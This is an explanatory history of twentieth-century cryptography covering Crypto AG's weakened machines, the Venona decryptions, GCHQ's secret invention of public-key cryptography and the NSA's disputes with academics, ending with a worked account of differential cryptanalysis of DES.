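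Western agencies did read messages enciphered on machines that they had helped to sell, though these machines came from Switzerland. Crypto AG, founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, sold cipher equipment to more than 120 governments. Hagelin had cooperated with American intelligence since the early 1950s, and in 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the firm. It sold many customers equipment that the two agencies had weakened so that they could read the messages. At its peak, the operation produced at least 40% of the NSA's decrypts from cipher machines, according to a CIA history that leaked in 2020. The BND left in 1993 and the CIA in 2018, so the arrangement lasted more than 65 years in various forms. It continued after Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and newspapers reported a few years later that the machines were rigged. Denmark,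 France, the Netherlands and Sweden also exploited the weakened machines through an alliance with the BND, so the advantage was not exclusive. The Soviet Union and China never bought them. Customers that wanted a stronger machine usually ordered it from Crypto AG, so the agencies were less likely to lose access as Bletchley had when the German navy added a rotor to the U-boats' Enigma.

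## The decryption of Soviet cables, called Venona, and the insiders who revealed it

The Soviet Union could not stop Venona by changing its ciphers, as Germany could have done with Enigma, because the Americans already had copies of the telegrams. Soviet officials had sent most of these between 1942 and 1945, and the Americans began to read them in 1946. Soviet spies told Moscow about the project by 1949 at the latest. The American government kept the project secret from the public until July 1995.

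### The one-time pad

A Soviet clerk enciphered a telegram in two steps. He first replaced each word or phrase with a four-digit number from a codebook. He then hid the numbers by adding random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and the receiver had. He added digit by digit without carrying, so 8 plus 4 made 2.

Suppose the codebook number for a word is 3815 and the next digits on the pad are 7492. The clerk adds them digit by digit, without carrying, and sends 0207. The receiver, who has the same pad, subtracts 7492 the same way, without borrowing, and gets 3815 back.

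Someone who intercepts 0207 learns nothing about the word. If the pad digits were 7492, the code number was 3815, but if they were 4067, it was 6240. For each of the 10,000 possible code numbers, exactly one set of pad digits would have produced 0207, and all the sets are equally likely because the digits are random. Trying every setting would in principle have worked against Enigma, but trying every possible pad produces every possible message, with no way to choose between them.

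The protection disappears if a clerk anywhere uses the same digits again.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Code number | 3815 | 6240 |
| Pad digits | 7492 | 7492 |
| Digits sent | 0207 | 3632 |

Subtracting 3632 from 0207, digit by digit and without borrowing, gives 7675, and so does subtracting 6240 from 3815. The pad digits cancel out, so a codebreaker who has never seen the pad knows the difference between the two code numbers.

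The codebreaker then guesses one of the numbers. If the guess is that message B contains 6240, a common number, then message A must contain 3815. If 3815 is also common, the guess is probably right, and it reveals the pad digits too. A wrong guess usually gives a number that rarely appears. A single match could be luck, so the codebreaker needs a long run of matches to rule that out.

### The pages printed twice

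In *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a volume of documents from the CIA and the NSA, the American codebreaker Cecil Phillips explains the Soviet mistake. For a few months in early 1942, the printing centre of the Soviet security service, later called the KGB, made two copies of more than 35,000 pad pages and bound the copies into different pads, often with different page numbers. Each page held 300 digits, enough for 75 code numbers. The duplicates began to appear in telegrams in mid-1942, and clerks had used most of them by the end of 1944.

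Phillips did not know why the centre had done this, though he noted that the Soviet government was under great strain at the time. Gonzalez (2020), in *William Weisband*, describes it as a calculated risk. She says Soviet cryptographers could not produce enough unique pages and assumed that no enemy would have the staff and time to find the duplicates. She cites no Soviet document for this, so the reason is still uncertain.

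Duplicating the pages would not have been a foolish risk. Each page had only one duplicate, and some experts thought that was too little to solve any messages. A codebreaker also needed both telegrams enciphered with the same page, and two different Soviet organisations might have sent them from different cities months apart.

### Reading the telegrams

*Venona*, a 1999 history by Haynes and Klehr, traces the project to Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence. He had heard rumours that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler, and he wanted to know what Soviet diplomats were telling Moscow. The US government had been collecting copies of international cables since 1939. On 1 February 1943 Gene Grabeel, until recently a schoolteacher, began sorting the Soviet ones at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia.

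Grabeel and her colleagues found that the telegrams used five cipher systems. More than half of the traffic concerned trade, mostly American war supplies for the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1943 Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found signs of duplicated pad pages in these trade telegrams. A year later Phillips and others discovered that some of these pages also appeared in another system, which turned out to be the KGB's.

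The KGB had made this easier on 1 May 1944, when its clerks began using a new way to show where on the pad a message started, which left the page numbers unconcealed. Benson and Warner suspect that a warning from Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, prompted the change. Currie had apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. If so, the earliest leak about the project helped the codebreakers.

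Removing the pad digits left strings of code numbers, and the codebreakers still had to work out what each number meant. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, did this by studying how the numbers were used together. He read his first phrase on 31 July 1946. Late that year he solved the table that clerks used to spell out English names, and on 20 December he read a two-year-old telegram listing leading scientists of the Manhattan Project.

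Accounts differ on whether Gardner had help from a captured codebook. According to the NSA, the codebreakers had no such help until 1953, when they matched a partly burned book to the KGB telegrams of 1942 and 1943. Finnish or German forces had taken the book from a Soviet consulate in Finland in 1941, and an American team had found a copy in Germany in 1945. But the FBI agent Robert Lamphere wrote in 1986 that Gardner kept a burned codebook in his office and found it very useful. Robert Benson, an NSA historian, replied that this was a different book, which Gardner used only to learn the vocabulary. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* finds the official story unconvincing. Benson wrote or co-wrote most of the official accounts, so their agreement is weak evidence. Either way, the codebreakers needed the duplicated pages, because a codebook could not have removed the pad digits.

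The share of telegrams they could read varied enormously, as the NSA figures show.

| Telegrams | Year | Share readable |
|---|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow | 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow | 1943 | 15% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow | 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow | 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence, between Washington and Moscow | 1943 | About 50% |

The project produced about 3,000 translations, many with gaps. More work might have filled some of the gaps, but nobody can fill the others without the Soviet archives, because the clerk had used pad pages that had no duplicates. The NSA closed the project on 1 October 1980, after a review found that its staff had exhausted the most important material.

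### Fuchs, the Rosenbergs and Maclean

The telegrams identified spies only by cover names, so the FBI had to find people who matched the details in them. One cover name belonged to a scientist on the Manhattan Project, and a telegram quoted from a paper he had written. By September 1949, within weeks of the first Soviet atomic test, the FBI had concluded that he was Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on the design of the bomb about four years earlier.

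Fuchs confessed to British investigators in January 1950, and his information led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold. Gold's evidence helped identify David Greenglass, who confessed in June and implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Rosenberg also matched the telegrams' description of an agent whose wife was called Ethel. The FBI arrested him in July.

Finding Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, took longer. In February 1949 the codebreakers noticed that some KGB telegrams quoted secret messages between London and the British embassy in Washington. The source appeared as "Material G", GOMMER and GOMER. Russian has no letter for the English "h" and usually substitutes a "g", but the codebreakers did not conclude until March 1951 that all these names meant HOMER. By early May Maclean was the only suspect. He fled to the Soviet Union on 25 May with another diplomat, Guy Burgess.

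Haynes and Klehr count 349 people in the United States whom the telegrams linked to Soviet intelligence. Investigators identified fewer than half of them. The telegrams also supported the testimony of Elizabeth Bentley, a former courier who named dozens of government employees to the FBI in 1945 but had no documents to prove her claims.

### Why prosecutors did not use the telegrams

The government hid the source of its evidence even when this weakened a prosecution. A decrypted Soviet telegram led the FBI to Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department. Agents planted tempting documents in her office and arrested her with a Soviet official in March 1949. At her trial, FBI agent Robert Lamphere testified that the bureau had first come to suspect her through a "confidential informant". Higher courts overturned both of her convictions.

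Theodore Hall, who had described the implosion bomb to the Soviet Union, was never tried, while Greenglass, a machinist who knew much less, went to prison. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and investigators had no other direct evidence against him.

Haynes and Klehr argue that the secrecy also led to the Rosenbergs' executions. The telegrams support the case against Julius but suggest that Ethel was mainly an accessory. They also point to other atomic spies who were probably more valuable than Greenglass. Haynes and Klehr think that if the public had known this, it would have blamed Julius less, and the court might have given him a life sentence. Their argument about Ethel is stronger because it rests on what the telegrams show about her role, while the one about Julius depends on a guess about what a judge would have done at the height of the Korean War.

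### Weisband and Philby

William Weisband had spied for the Soviet Union since 1934 and joined the Russian section at Arlington Hall in 1945. A native Russian speaker, he advised several teams on the language and often wandered into rooms where he had no work. Gardner remembered Weisband watching him extract the list of atomic scientists. Top Secret Umbra's *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*, a 2003 paper by Benson and his NSA colleague John Schindler, cites a former KGB officer who confirmed that Weisband had told Moscow about it.

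Venona helped to catch Weisband. In 1949 it led the FBI to a Soviet agent who pointed investigators towards Jones Orin York, an aircraft worker in California. York told them in April 1950 that Weisband had been his Soviet contact during 1941 and 1942. The codebreaking agency suspended Weisband the following month. He denied spying, and a court jailed him for a year for failing to appear before a grand jury. The government never charged him with espionage because a trial would have drawn attention to the codebreaking. In 1967 a KGB officer brought a bag of cash to his house in Virginia as a reward, but Weisband had died a week earlier.

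Kim Philby arrived in Washington in the autumn of 1949 as the British intelligence liaison officer and regularly received summaries of the translations. According to notes from a KGB file, he had learned by late September that investigators believed Klaus Fuchs was the atomic spy in the telegrams. In October Moscow began to warn American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to escape through Mexico. The courier Lona Cohen and her husband got away. The CIA did not receive its first translations until 1953, more than three years after Philby began reading them.

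Benson and Warner point out that Moscow could not use this information freely, because protecting every agent would have exposed Philby. The information also came too late to protect the telegrams, since Soviet clerks had already used most of the duplicated pages. The main exception was the KGB office in Canberra, which used duplicated pages until 1948. The codebreakers read some of its telegrams soon after they were sent, and a prompt warning could still have stopped them from reading new ones.

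### Black Friday

In 1948 the Americans also lost access to the Soviet government's current messages. Since the war, American and British codebreakers had broken several important Soviet military and civilian ciphers in a separate effort codenamed Bourbon. They learned about Soviet forces and industry from these messages until the Soviet Union changed the ciphers.

Venona's codebreakers kept making progress after the Soviets changed their ciphers, though Gonzalez treats the change as the point at which progress stopped. They solved most of the New York telegrams between 1947 and 1952, and they identified Fuchs, Rosenberg and Maclean after the change. An internal NSA history by Benson and Phillips concluded that the loss of access to Soviet messages had nothing to do with Venona, and Coldspur agrees.

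The NSA's staff called the loss Black Friday, and Coldspur dates it to 29 October 1948, when the Soviet Union changed its ciphers and radio procedures all at once. Top Secret Umbra calls this sudden change a legend. Benson and Schindler found that access disappeared gradually from mid-1948, until the codebreakers could no longer read any of the five most secret systems. In July 1948 Weisband asked his KGB handler to have the ciphers changed more slowly, in case the Americans began to suspect him, which supports their account. October may still have brought the largest single change.

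The best evidence against Weisband is a KGB memo. In it, KGB officers wrote that his documents had allowed them to take "a number of defensive measures", which had made American codebreaking less effective. Benson and Schindler date the memo to 1948 and Gonzalez to 1949. The officers had a motive to exaggerate their agent's achievements, but Weisband's request to slow down suggests that they were acting on his reports.

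Some of the changes could also have been routine, since Soviet organisations replaced their codebooks every few years. Routine replacement does not easily explain the loss of five systems within months, but the memo does not attribute every change to Weisband. He probably caused much of the loss, though some of the new ciphers might have been introduced without him.

Gonzalez argues that the loss left the United States unaware of the supplies Moscow was sending to North Korea, and that with a warning it might have avoided the Korean War. Codebreakers who could still follow Soviet military supplies might well have noticed the shipments. But it is much more doubtful that Washington would then have deterred the invasion, because it would have had to interpret the shipments correctly and decide in advance to defend South Korea.

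The codebreaking service had access to the current ciphers for about three years. After losing it, the service went on reading the old telegrams for another 32 years.

### Moscow knew before the American public did

No government outside the Western alliance appears to have read the Venona telegrams independently, so the monopoly lasted 34 years, from 1946 until the project closed in 1980. Its useful period was shorter, because Venona exposed few new spies after the early 1950s, and by 1957 American counterintelligence again depended mainly on defectors and informants. The CIA continued to use the translations to check what defectors told it.

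The secrecy lasted 49 years if it ended with the official release in July 1995. Newspapers had hinted at the project in 1948, when they reported Bentley's claim that a presidential aide had told the Soviets about an American attempt to break their code. The journalist David Martin described the project in a 1980 book, and Lamphere and the British intelligence officer Peter Wright gave fuller accounts in 1986 and 1987. These books contained errors, and readers could not check them because the translations were still secret. Moscow knew about the project by 1949, 31 years before Martin's book and 46 years before the official release.

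President Truman may not have known either. Haynes and Klehr think that General Omar Bradley, the Army's chief of staff, decided not to tell him because the White House leaked information. Benson and Warner found no definite evidence that anyone briefed him. Truman continued to dismiss the charges against former officials, including those the telegrams supported, as a political trick.

There was still some reason to keep the secret after Moscow knew it. Philby had left Washington in 1951, and Soviet intelligence could not be sure which telegrams the codebreakers had solved since then, or which agents they had identified. Benson and Warner add that military leaders, fearing war with the Soviet Union, were unwilling to give up any advantage in codebreaking. This justification weakened as the telegrams aged.

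Haynes and Klehr blame the secrecy for decades of false history. Many historians concluded that Soviet espionage had been minor and that the accused were innocent, while Senator Joseph McCarthy could lump loyal officials such as George Marshall together with real spies. Even some American intelligence officers, who had no access to the translations, regarded the spy cases as hysteria. Publication would have settled the argument over Julius Rosenberg's guilt much earlier. It might not have calmed public fears in the 1950s, because the public would also have learned that nearly 200 Soviet contacts remained unidentified.

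## Public-key cryptography, invented in secret at GCHQ and again in public

Enigma and the Soviet one-time pad both required a courier to bring the sender and the receiver the same secret key before they could exchange messages. An enemy who copied the key on the way could read every message encrypted with it. Public-key cryptography, which GCHQ discovered in the early 1970s and kept secret until 1997, removes the need for a courier.

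By the 1960s delivering keys had become a serious expense. In G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024), Cocks recalls that the armed forces were giving cipher equipment to ever smaller units, and that staff had to deliver every key by hand, guard it and destroy it after use. A network of 1,000 stations needs 499,500 different keys if every pair is to communicate privately. Singh writes in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999) that senior British officers foresaw a time when every soldier would carry a radio. Early in 1969 they asked James Ellis of GCHQ to look into the key delivery problem. Even a 10% saving would have made a real difference to the military's security budget.

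Hardly anyone thought secure communication was possible without a shared secret key. The receiver and an eavesdropper pick up the same signal, so if the receiver knows nothing extra, the eavesdropper can read whatever the receiver can. Ellis had also believed that a shared key was necessary.

### Ellis's proof

He changed his mind after finding an American report from 1944, in which an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed a way to protect a telephone call. The receiver adds loud noise to the line while the sender speaks. An eavesdropper hears only noise, but the receiver knows what he added and can subtract it. The old argument had assumed that the receiver only listens, but here he helps hide the message, using a secret he never shared with the sender.

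In *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis (1970) showed that the same trick was possible with numbers. He imagined three enormous books of tables, which anyone may own, including the eavesdropper. Suppose the receiver picks the number 58 and tells nobody. He looks up entry 58 in the first book, finds 7103, and sends that. The sender wants to send message number 12, so he turns to page 7103 of the second book, finds 4466 on line 12, and sends that back. The receiver turns to page 58 of the third book, where line 4466 gives him 12.

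Whoever compiles the books fills the first two in random order, then fills the third so that this always works. The eavesdropper has 7103, 4466 and all three books, but to read the message he has to search the whole first book for 7103, or the whole of page 7103 for 4466. If the numbers are 100 bits long, each search covers about 10³⁰ entries. At a billion entries a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

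Nobody could compile such books, since the second alone would need about 10⁶⁰ entries. Ellis replied that any cipher machine is equivalent to a table that gives an output for every input, so if tables with the right properties can exist, perhaps a machine can too. He had not found one, and he warned that the gap between showing that something is possible and doing it "can be immense". His proof was still useful because it meant that no theorem could show the search was pointless.

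According to *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008), when public-key cryptography was first proposed at GCHQ, the chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but could not think of a way to build it. Mathematicians and engineers studied the problem from 1970 to 1973 without useful results.

### Cocks's method and RSA

Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973, after dropping a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, described Ellis's idea to him as a search for a function that is easy to do and hard to undo. Cocks thought of multiplying two prime numbers, since multiplying is easy and recovering the primes from a large product is very hard. He did not know how many people had already failed at the problem, and he told Singh that solving it took him no more than half an hour.

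The method works with any two suitable primes. Real ones have to be enormous, but 3 and 11 are enough to show the steps.

| Step | With small numbers |
|---|---|
| The receiver picks two primes, P and Q, and keeps them secret | 3 and 11 |
| He multiplies them and openly sends the product, N | 33 |
| The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder | 2³³ = 8,589,934,592, which leaves 8 |
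| The receiver finds a number d for which N × d leaves 1 when divided by (P − 1) × (Q − 1) | 33 × 17 = 561, which leaves 1 when divided by 20 |
| He raises what he received to the power d, divides by N and keeps the remainder | 8¹⁷ leaves 2, the original message |

This works because when the powers of any number are divided by 33, the remainders repeat every 20 powers. Enciphering and then deciphering raises the message to the 561st power, which is 28 cycles of 20 after the first, so it leaves the same remainder as the message itself. An eavesdropper knows 33 and 8, but to find 17 he needs to know that 33 is 3 × 11.

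Cocks deciphered messages with two shorter calculations, one for each prime. In the example, 8⁷ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11, and 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number below 33 that leaves both remainders is 2. This takes less work than one long calculation. Programmers later used the same shortcut for RSA, the version that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found at MIT in 1977.

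In RSA the receiver can choose the sender's exponent, whereas Cocks always used N. With the same primes, the receiver could choose 3 as the sender's exponent instead of 33, and decrypt with 7 instead of 17. The sender then calculates only 2³ = 8, and the receiver divides 8⁷ by 33 to get the remainder 2. Ellis regarded Cocks's method as a special case of RSA.

### Williamson's key exchange

Early in 1974 Cocks explained his method to Malcolm Williamson, an old school friend who had just joined GCHQ. Williamson did not believe it. He spent five hours at home, against the rules, looking for a mistake and found another method instead.

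*Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974), written that January, describes the first version, which works like sending a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and sends it. The receiver adds his own lock and returns it. The sender removes the first lock and sends the box again, and the receiver removes the second. Instead of using padlocks, each person raises the message to a secret power, and these powers can be applied and undone in any order. The method requires three transmissions for each message.

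He thought of a simpler version in the autumn of 1974. Two people openly agree on two numbers, say 2 and 13. One picks a secret power, 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴ after division by 13, which is 3. The other picks 5 and sends the remainder of 2⁵, which is 6. The first raises 6 to the power 4, the second raises 3 to the power 5, and both get a remainder of 9, which they can use as the key for an ordinary cipher. An eavesdropper who sees 3 and 6 would have to work out a secret power from its remainder, which is very hard when the numbers are large.

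Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published this exchange in November 1976, though their version allowed only a prime number where Williamson's was more general. Singh's account suggests that Williamson found it during those five hours in early 1974, but Williamson's note from that January describes only the three-way exchange.

### Why GCHQ did not use it

Ellis had been trying to save money, and the new methods would have cost more than the couriers. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that GCHQ would have needed special hardware, which would still have been very slow. He thinks GCHQ was right to decide against it. GCHQ's engineers preferred Williamson's method to Cocks's.

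Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, enough to encrypt about 320 teleprinter characters if used directly. He thought special equipment could easily reach telegraph speed, so cost was probably a bigger obstacle than feasibility.

Williamson also had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", GCHQ's name for the technique. He had no proof that his method was secure. He admitted that nobody had such a proof for ordinary ciphers either, though those had at least survived years of attack. His caution looks reasonable, since Shamir broke a third public-key method in 1982. Hellman and Ralph Merkle had based that method on a hard puzzle about adding up numbers, but Shamir broke it without solving the hard puzzle.

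GCHQ also worried about impostors. If a spy sent the embassy his own N and claimed that it came from London, the embassy would encipher its messages so that only the spy could read them. A courier whom the embassy recognised would prevent this, but sending the number over a wire would not.

Finally, nobody was pressing for the method to be used. In the 1970s governments were almost the only users of serious cryptography, and they already had a working system of couriers. Williamson wrote his note on making the method cheaper in reply to calculations of its cost, and he began by apologising for the delay.

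### The academics arrive

Ralph Merkle, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, had a similar idea in the autumn of 1974. In his scheme, the sender makes a million small puzzles, each hiding a serial number and a key, and sends them all. The receiver picks one at random, solves it, and sends back its serial number. The sender looks up the key that goes with that number. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle the receiver picked, so he has to solve half a million on average. This gives much less protection than Cocks's method, because a rival with enough computers can do the extra work. Merkle's paper did not appear until 1978.

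Diffie and Hellman, at Stanford, proposed public-key cryptography in a conference paper in June 1976, without a working example. Ellis remarked, "They are where I started in 1969". In a classified paper that July, he judged that they had little idea how to build a working system. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, they had worked out their key exchange about a month later. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman set out RSA in a memo on 4 April 1977.

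| Result | At GCHQ | Outside | Exclusive period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that no shared secret is needed | January 1970 | June 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 6 years 5 months |
| The method with two primes | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 3 years 4½ months |
| The key exchange | Autumn 1974, written up 10 August 1976 | November 1976, Diffie and Hellman | About 2 years, or 3 months from the write-up |

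The first figure falls to less than five years if Merkle's unpublished scheme ends the exclusive period, as it arguably should, because he had grasped the same idea. If Diffie and Hellman had the key exchange by August 1976, the month Williamson wrote down his version, GCHQ had no documented lead on it.

GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, while the academics made the same step in ten months. Any mathematician could read Diffie and Hellman's paper, but GCHQ's few mathematicians had to be told about the problem, and Cocks heard of it by chance. He learned of RSA while reading Scientific American over lunch.

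### The NSA against the professors

The NSA knew what GCHQ had done. Singh dates this to the early 1980s, but Bomgardner quotes an internal memo of 15 October 1976 by Andrew Arenth, of the agency's communications security staff. Arenth credited Williamson's top secret 1974 paper and concluded that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work, warning that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but two journalists from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative, according to Wallerstein's 1982 study for the National Academies, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*.

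Hellman was due to present new work with two students, Merkle and Steve Pohlig, at Cornell University on 10 October. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Stanford's lawyer thought the talks were legal but told Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him if a court found him guilty. On the lawyer's advice, Hellman spoke while the students stood beside him on stage, and nobody was prosecuted. By the time of the talks, Scientific American had described RSA, and 7,000 people had written to MIT for the technical report.

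The government did silence one academic for a while. George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret, threatening him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed it. After protests, it withdrew the order in June 1978.

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director the week of Meyer's letter, first sought a law to restrict cryptography the way the Atomic Energy Act restricted nuclear information. An internal NSA history called his bill "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade and President Carter's officials wanted to protect academic freedom.

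Money was another way to influence researchers. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much American research, sent grant applications on cryptography to the NSA for comment. The NSA had approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA, because his description was too general to alarm anyone. In 1980 the NSA told the foundation that publishing the results of new proposals from Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and offered to discuss funding the work instead. The foundation funded both proposals anyway, on condition that the researchers report anything that might need to be secret. MIT objected to the wording of this condition and got it changed.

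Inman settled for a voluntary system, in which authors sent the NSA their papers when they submitted them to a journal. By 1982 the agency had read about 46 papers and found problems in two, which the authors helped to resolve. The agency still worried that it might miss a breakthrough. The system lasted about ten years and broke down as more people found uses for cryptography.

### Who was first, and was it twice?

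There is good evidence that the academics worked independently. The NSA had more reason than anyone to suspect a leak, yet it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen classified material. The academics also found the key exchange before the method based on primes, the opposite of the order at GCHQ. They published their idea before they had any way to carry it out, which would be strange if someone had told them about Cocks's work. They could have heard a vague hint that secret agencies had something similar, and their mathematics would not show it, but nobody has produced evidence of such a hint.

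GCHQ's claim also needed checking, because its proof at first consisted of copies it had typed out itself. The security researcher Ross Anderson questioned whether they were genuine. Arenth's memo helps because he wrote it six months before the MIT memo on RSA, but it supports only Williamson's work. Diffie accepted the British claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

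Inman is said to have claimed, when he ran the NSA, that the agency had known of public-key cryptography for about a decade before the academics published it. In 1998 Schneier still considered the question open. The claim is possible, since the NSA kept other discoveries secret, including differential cryptanalysis. But Arenth's secret memo traced the key exchange to Williamson and, as far as Bomgardner reports, mentioned no earlier American work, which Arenth had no obvious reason to leave out. Without a document from the 1960s to support the NSA, Ellis has the better claim to having been first.

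### Twenty-one years of unnecessary silence

When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted GCHQ to block it by publishing its own work, but his managers refused. GCHQ had not sought a patent, partly because a patent would have revealed the method and partly because it was unclear whether anyone could patent mathematics.

Diffie heard a rumour about GCHQ's work and went to see Ellis in Cheltenham in September 1982. As Singh tells it, Ellis finally whispered that "you people did much more with it than we did". In a classified memo written afterwards, Ellis reported asking Diffie, "Who said I did?" Ellis had good reason to make himself sound discreet to his employers, and Diffie's version may have changed in the fifteen years before Singh wrote it down.

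GCHQ considered publishing in 1984, when its security branch wanted to win the confidence of customers beyond the armed forces and diplomats. Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis, told Singh that managers dropped the plan because of the uproar over *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former intelligence officer Peter Wright. The book appeared only in 1987, so either the plan survived longer than Walton remembered or the row over Wright began before the book came out. Ellis also wrote his history of the invention in 1987, saying it was now appropriate to tell the story, but GCHQ kept the history secret for another ten years.

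LinuxSecurity's summary of an interview with Cocks and a former chief scientist of GCHQ gives a different reason for the secrecy, that publication would have revealed how closely GCHQ worked with the NSA. That might explain why GCHQ didn't publish in the 1970s, but not why embarrassment over a memoir could stop a release that managers had nearly approved.

The secrecy ended because Cocks was due to speak about RSA at a conference in Cirencester in 1997, where someone was likely to ask whether he had invented it. Under GCHQ's rules he would have had to lie, so GCHQ let him begin with the history instead. He gave the talk on 18 December. An account by Ellis, who had died on 25 November, was already on the internet by 16 December, when *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (Blaze, 1997) recommended it to a mailing list of cryptographers.

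### What the lead was worth

A secret method can help its holder in two ways. The holder can use it, and rivals have to do without it.

As far as anyone outside knows, GCHQ got nothing from inventing public-key cryptography first. It also missed that the method could produce digital signatures, which would have solved much of the problem of impostors. In Cocks's example, the receiver could take the message 2, raise it to his secret power 17, divide by 33 and publish the remainder, 29. Anyone could then raise 29 to the public power 33, divide by 33 again, get back a remainder of 2, and know that only the owner of the secret could have sent it. None of the four notes that Ellis, Cocks and Williamson wrote between 1970 and 1976 mentions signatures, whereas Rivest, Shamir and Adleman put them in the title of their paper. Even in 1987, when Ellis praised RSA for using the same process in both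 directions, his only reason was that it simplified the equipment.

The second benefit is harder to dismiss, because GCHQ and the NSA depended on reading other countries' messages. If Cocks had published in 1973, foreign governments might have had better ciphers sooner. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, feared this in 1979, when he wrote that the agency's technical advantage "will certainly be eroded". But Inman later said that foreign governments and companies had adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he had expected, and that the damage was smaller than he had feared. Computers were then too slow for the method to be useful to GCHQ or anyone else, so a few more years of secrecy would have denied rivals very little.

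## Differential cryptanalysis, known to IBM and the NSA before it was published

Academics took about fifteen years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, compared with a little over three to catch up with GCHQ's public-key method. IBM had found this way of breaking ciphers by 1974, and the NSA apparently already knew of it. IBM used it to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data, but did not explain this until the 1990s.

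### How DES works

Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the work on DES began in the early 1970s, when a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. A thief who recorded an unencrypted message authorising a payment could have replayed it until the machine was empty.

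DES is a block cipher that enciphers a message 64 bits, or eight characters, at a time, using a 56-bit key. It repeats the same step, called a round, 16 times. Each round takes one half of the block, expands it from 32 bits to 48 by repeating some bits, and mixes in 48 bits of the key. Mixing compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Eight substitution tables, known as S-boxes, then replace each group of six bits with four. Finally, the round shuffles the resulting 32 bits, mixes them into the other half of the block and swaps the halves.

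Without the tables, DES would be so regular that a codebreaker could write the whole cipher as simple equations and solve for the key.

### Following a difference through a table

As with the duplicated Soviet pads, the attack makes the unknown key cancel out. The attacker chooses which bits differ between two messages and has both enciphered. The key flips the same bits in both, so their difference stays the same. For example, 010 and 011 differ only in the last bit. Mixing in the key 110 turns them into 100 and 101, which still differ only in the last bit.

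The table does change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. A toy table with three bits in and two bits out shows this.

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 00 | 01 | 11 | 00 | 11 | 01 | 10 |

The four pairs of inputs that differ by 001 are 000 and 001, 010 and 011, 100 and 101, and 110 and 111. Their outputs differ by 10, 10, 11 and 11, respectively. Counting how often each output difference occurs for each input difference gives the difference table.

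| Input difference | Output difference 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 011 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 100, 101, 110 or 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the secret key is 110. The attacker sends in 010 and 011 and finds that the outputs differ by 11. He cannot see the outputs themselves, because a real cipher mixes them with data he doesn't know, but he can often work out how they differ. The only pairs with an input difference of 001 that give 11 are 100 with 101 and 110 with 111. The key must have turned 010 into one of these four numbers, so it is 110, 111, 100 or 101. He then sends in 001 and 101, and the outputs differ by 01. The only pair with an input difference of 100 that gives 01 is 011 with 111, so the key is 010 or 110. Since only 110 is on both lists, it must be the key.

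In DES the attacker sees the text only after the last round, so he has to predict how the difference between a pair of texts will change through the earlier rounds. He picks the most likely sequence of changes and has many pairs encrypted. Pairs that follow this sequence all point to the right key bits in the last round, while the others point to roughly random ones. With enough pairs, the right key bits come up most often.

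The best path for DES disturbs three neighbouring tables in every second round and none in between. The three tables cancel the difference with a probability of 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. The path has to hold for 12 of the 16 rounds, so the tables must cancel the difference six times, which has a probability of about 1 in 160 trillion. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) puts the requirement at about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or 140 trillion. A symmetry in DES halves the 2⁵⁶ keys, so trying them one by one takes up to 2⁵⁵ trials, 256 times the number of chosen messages.

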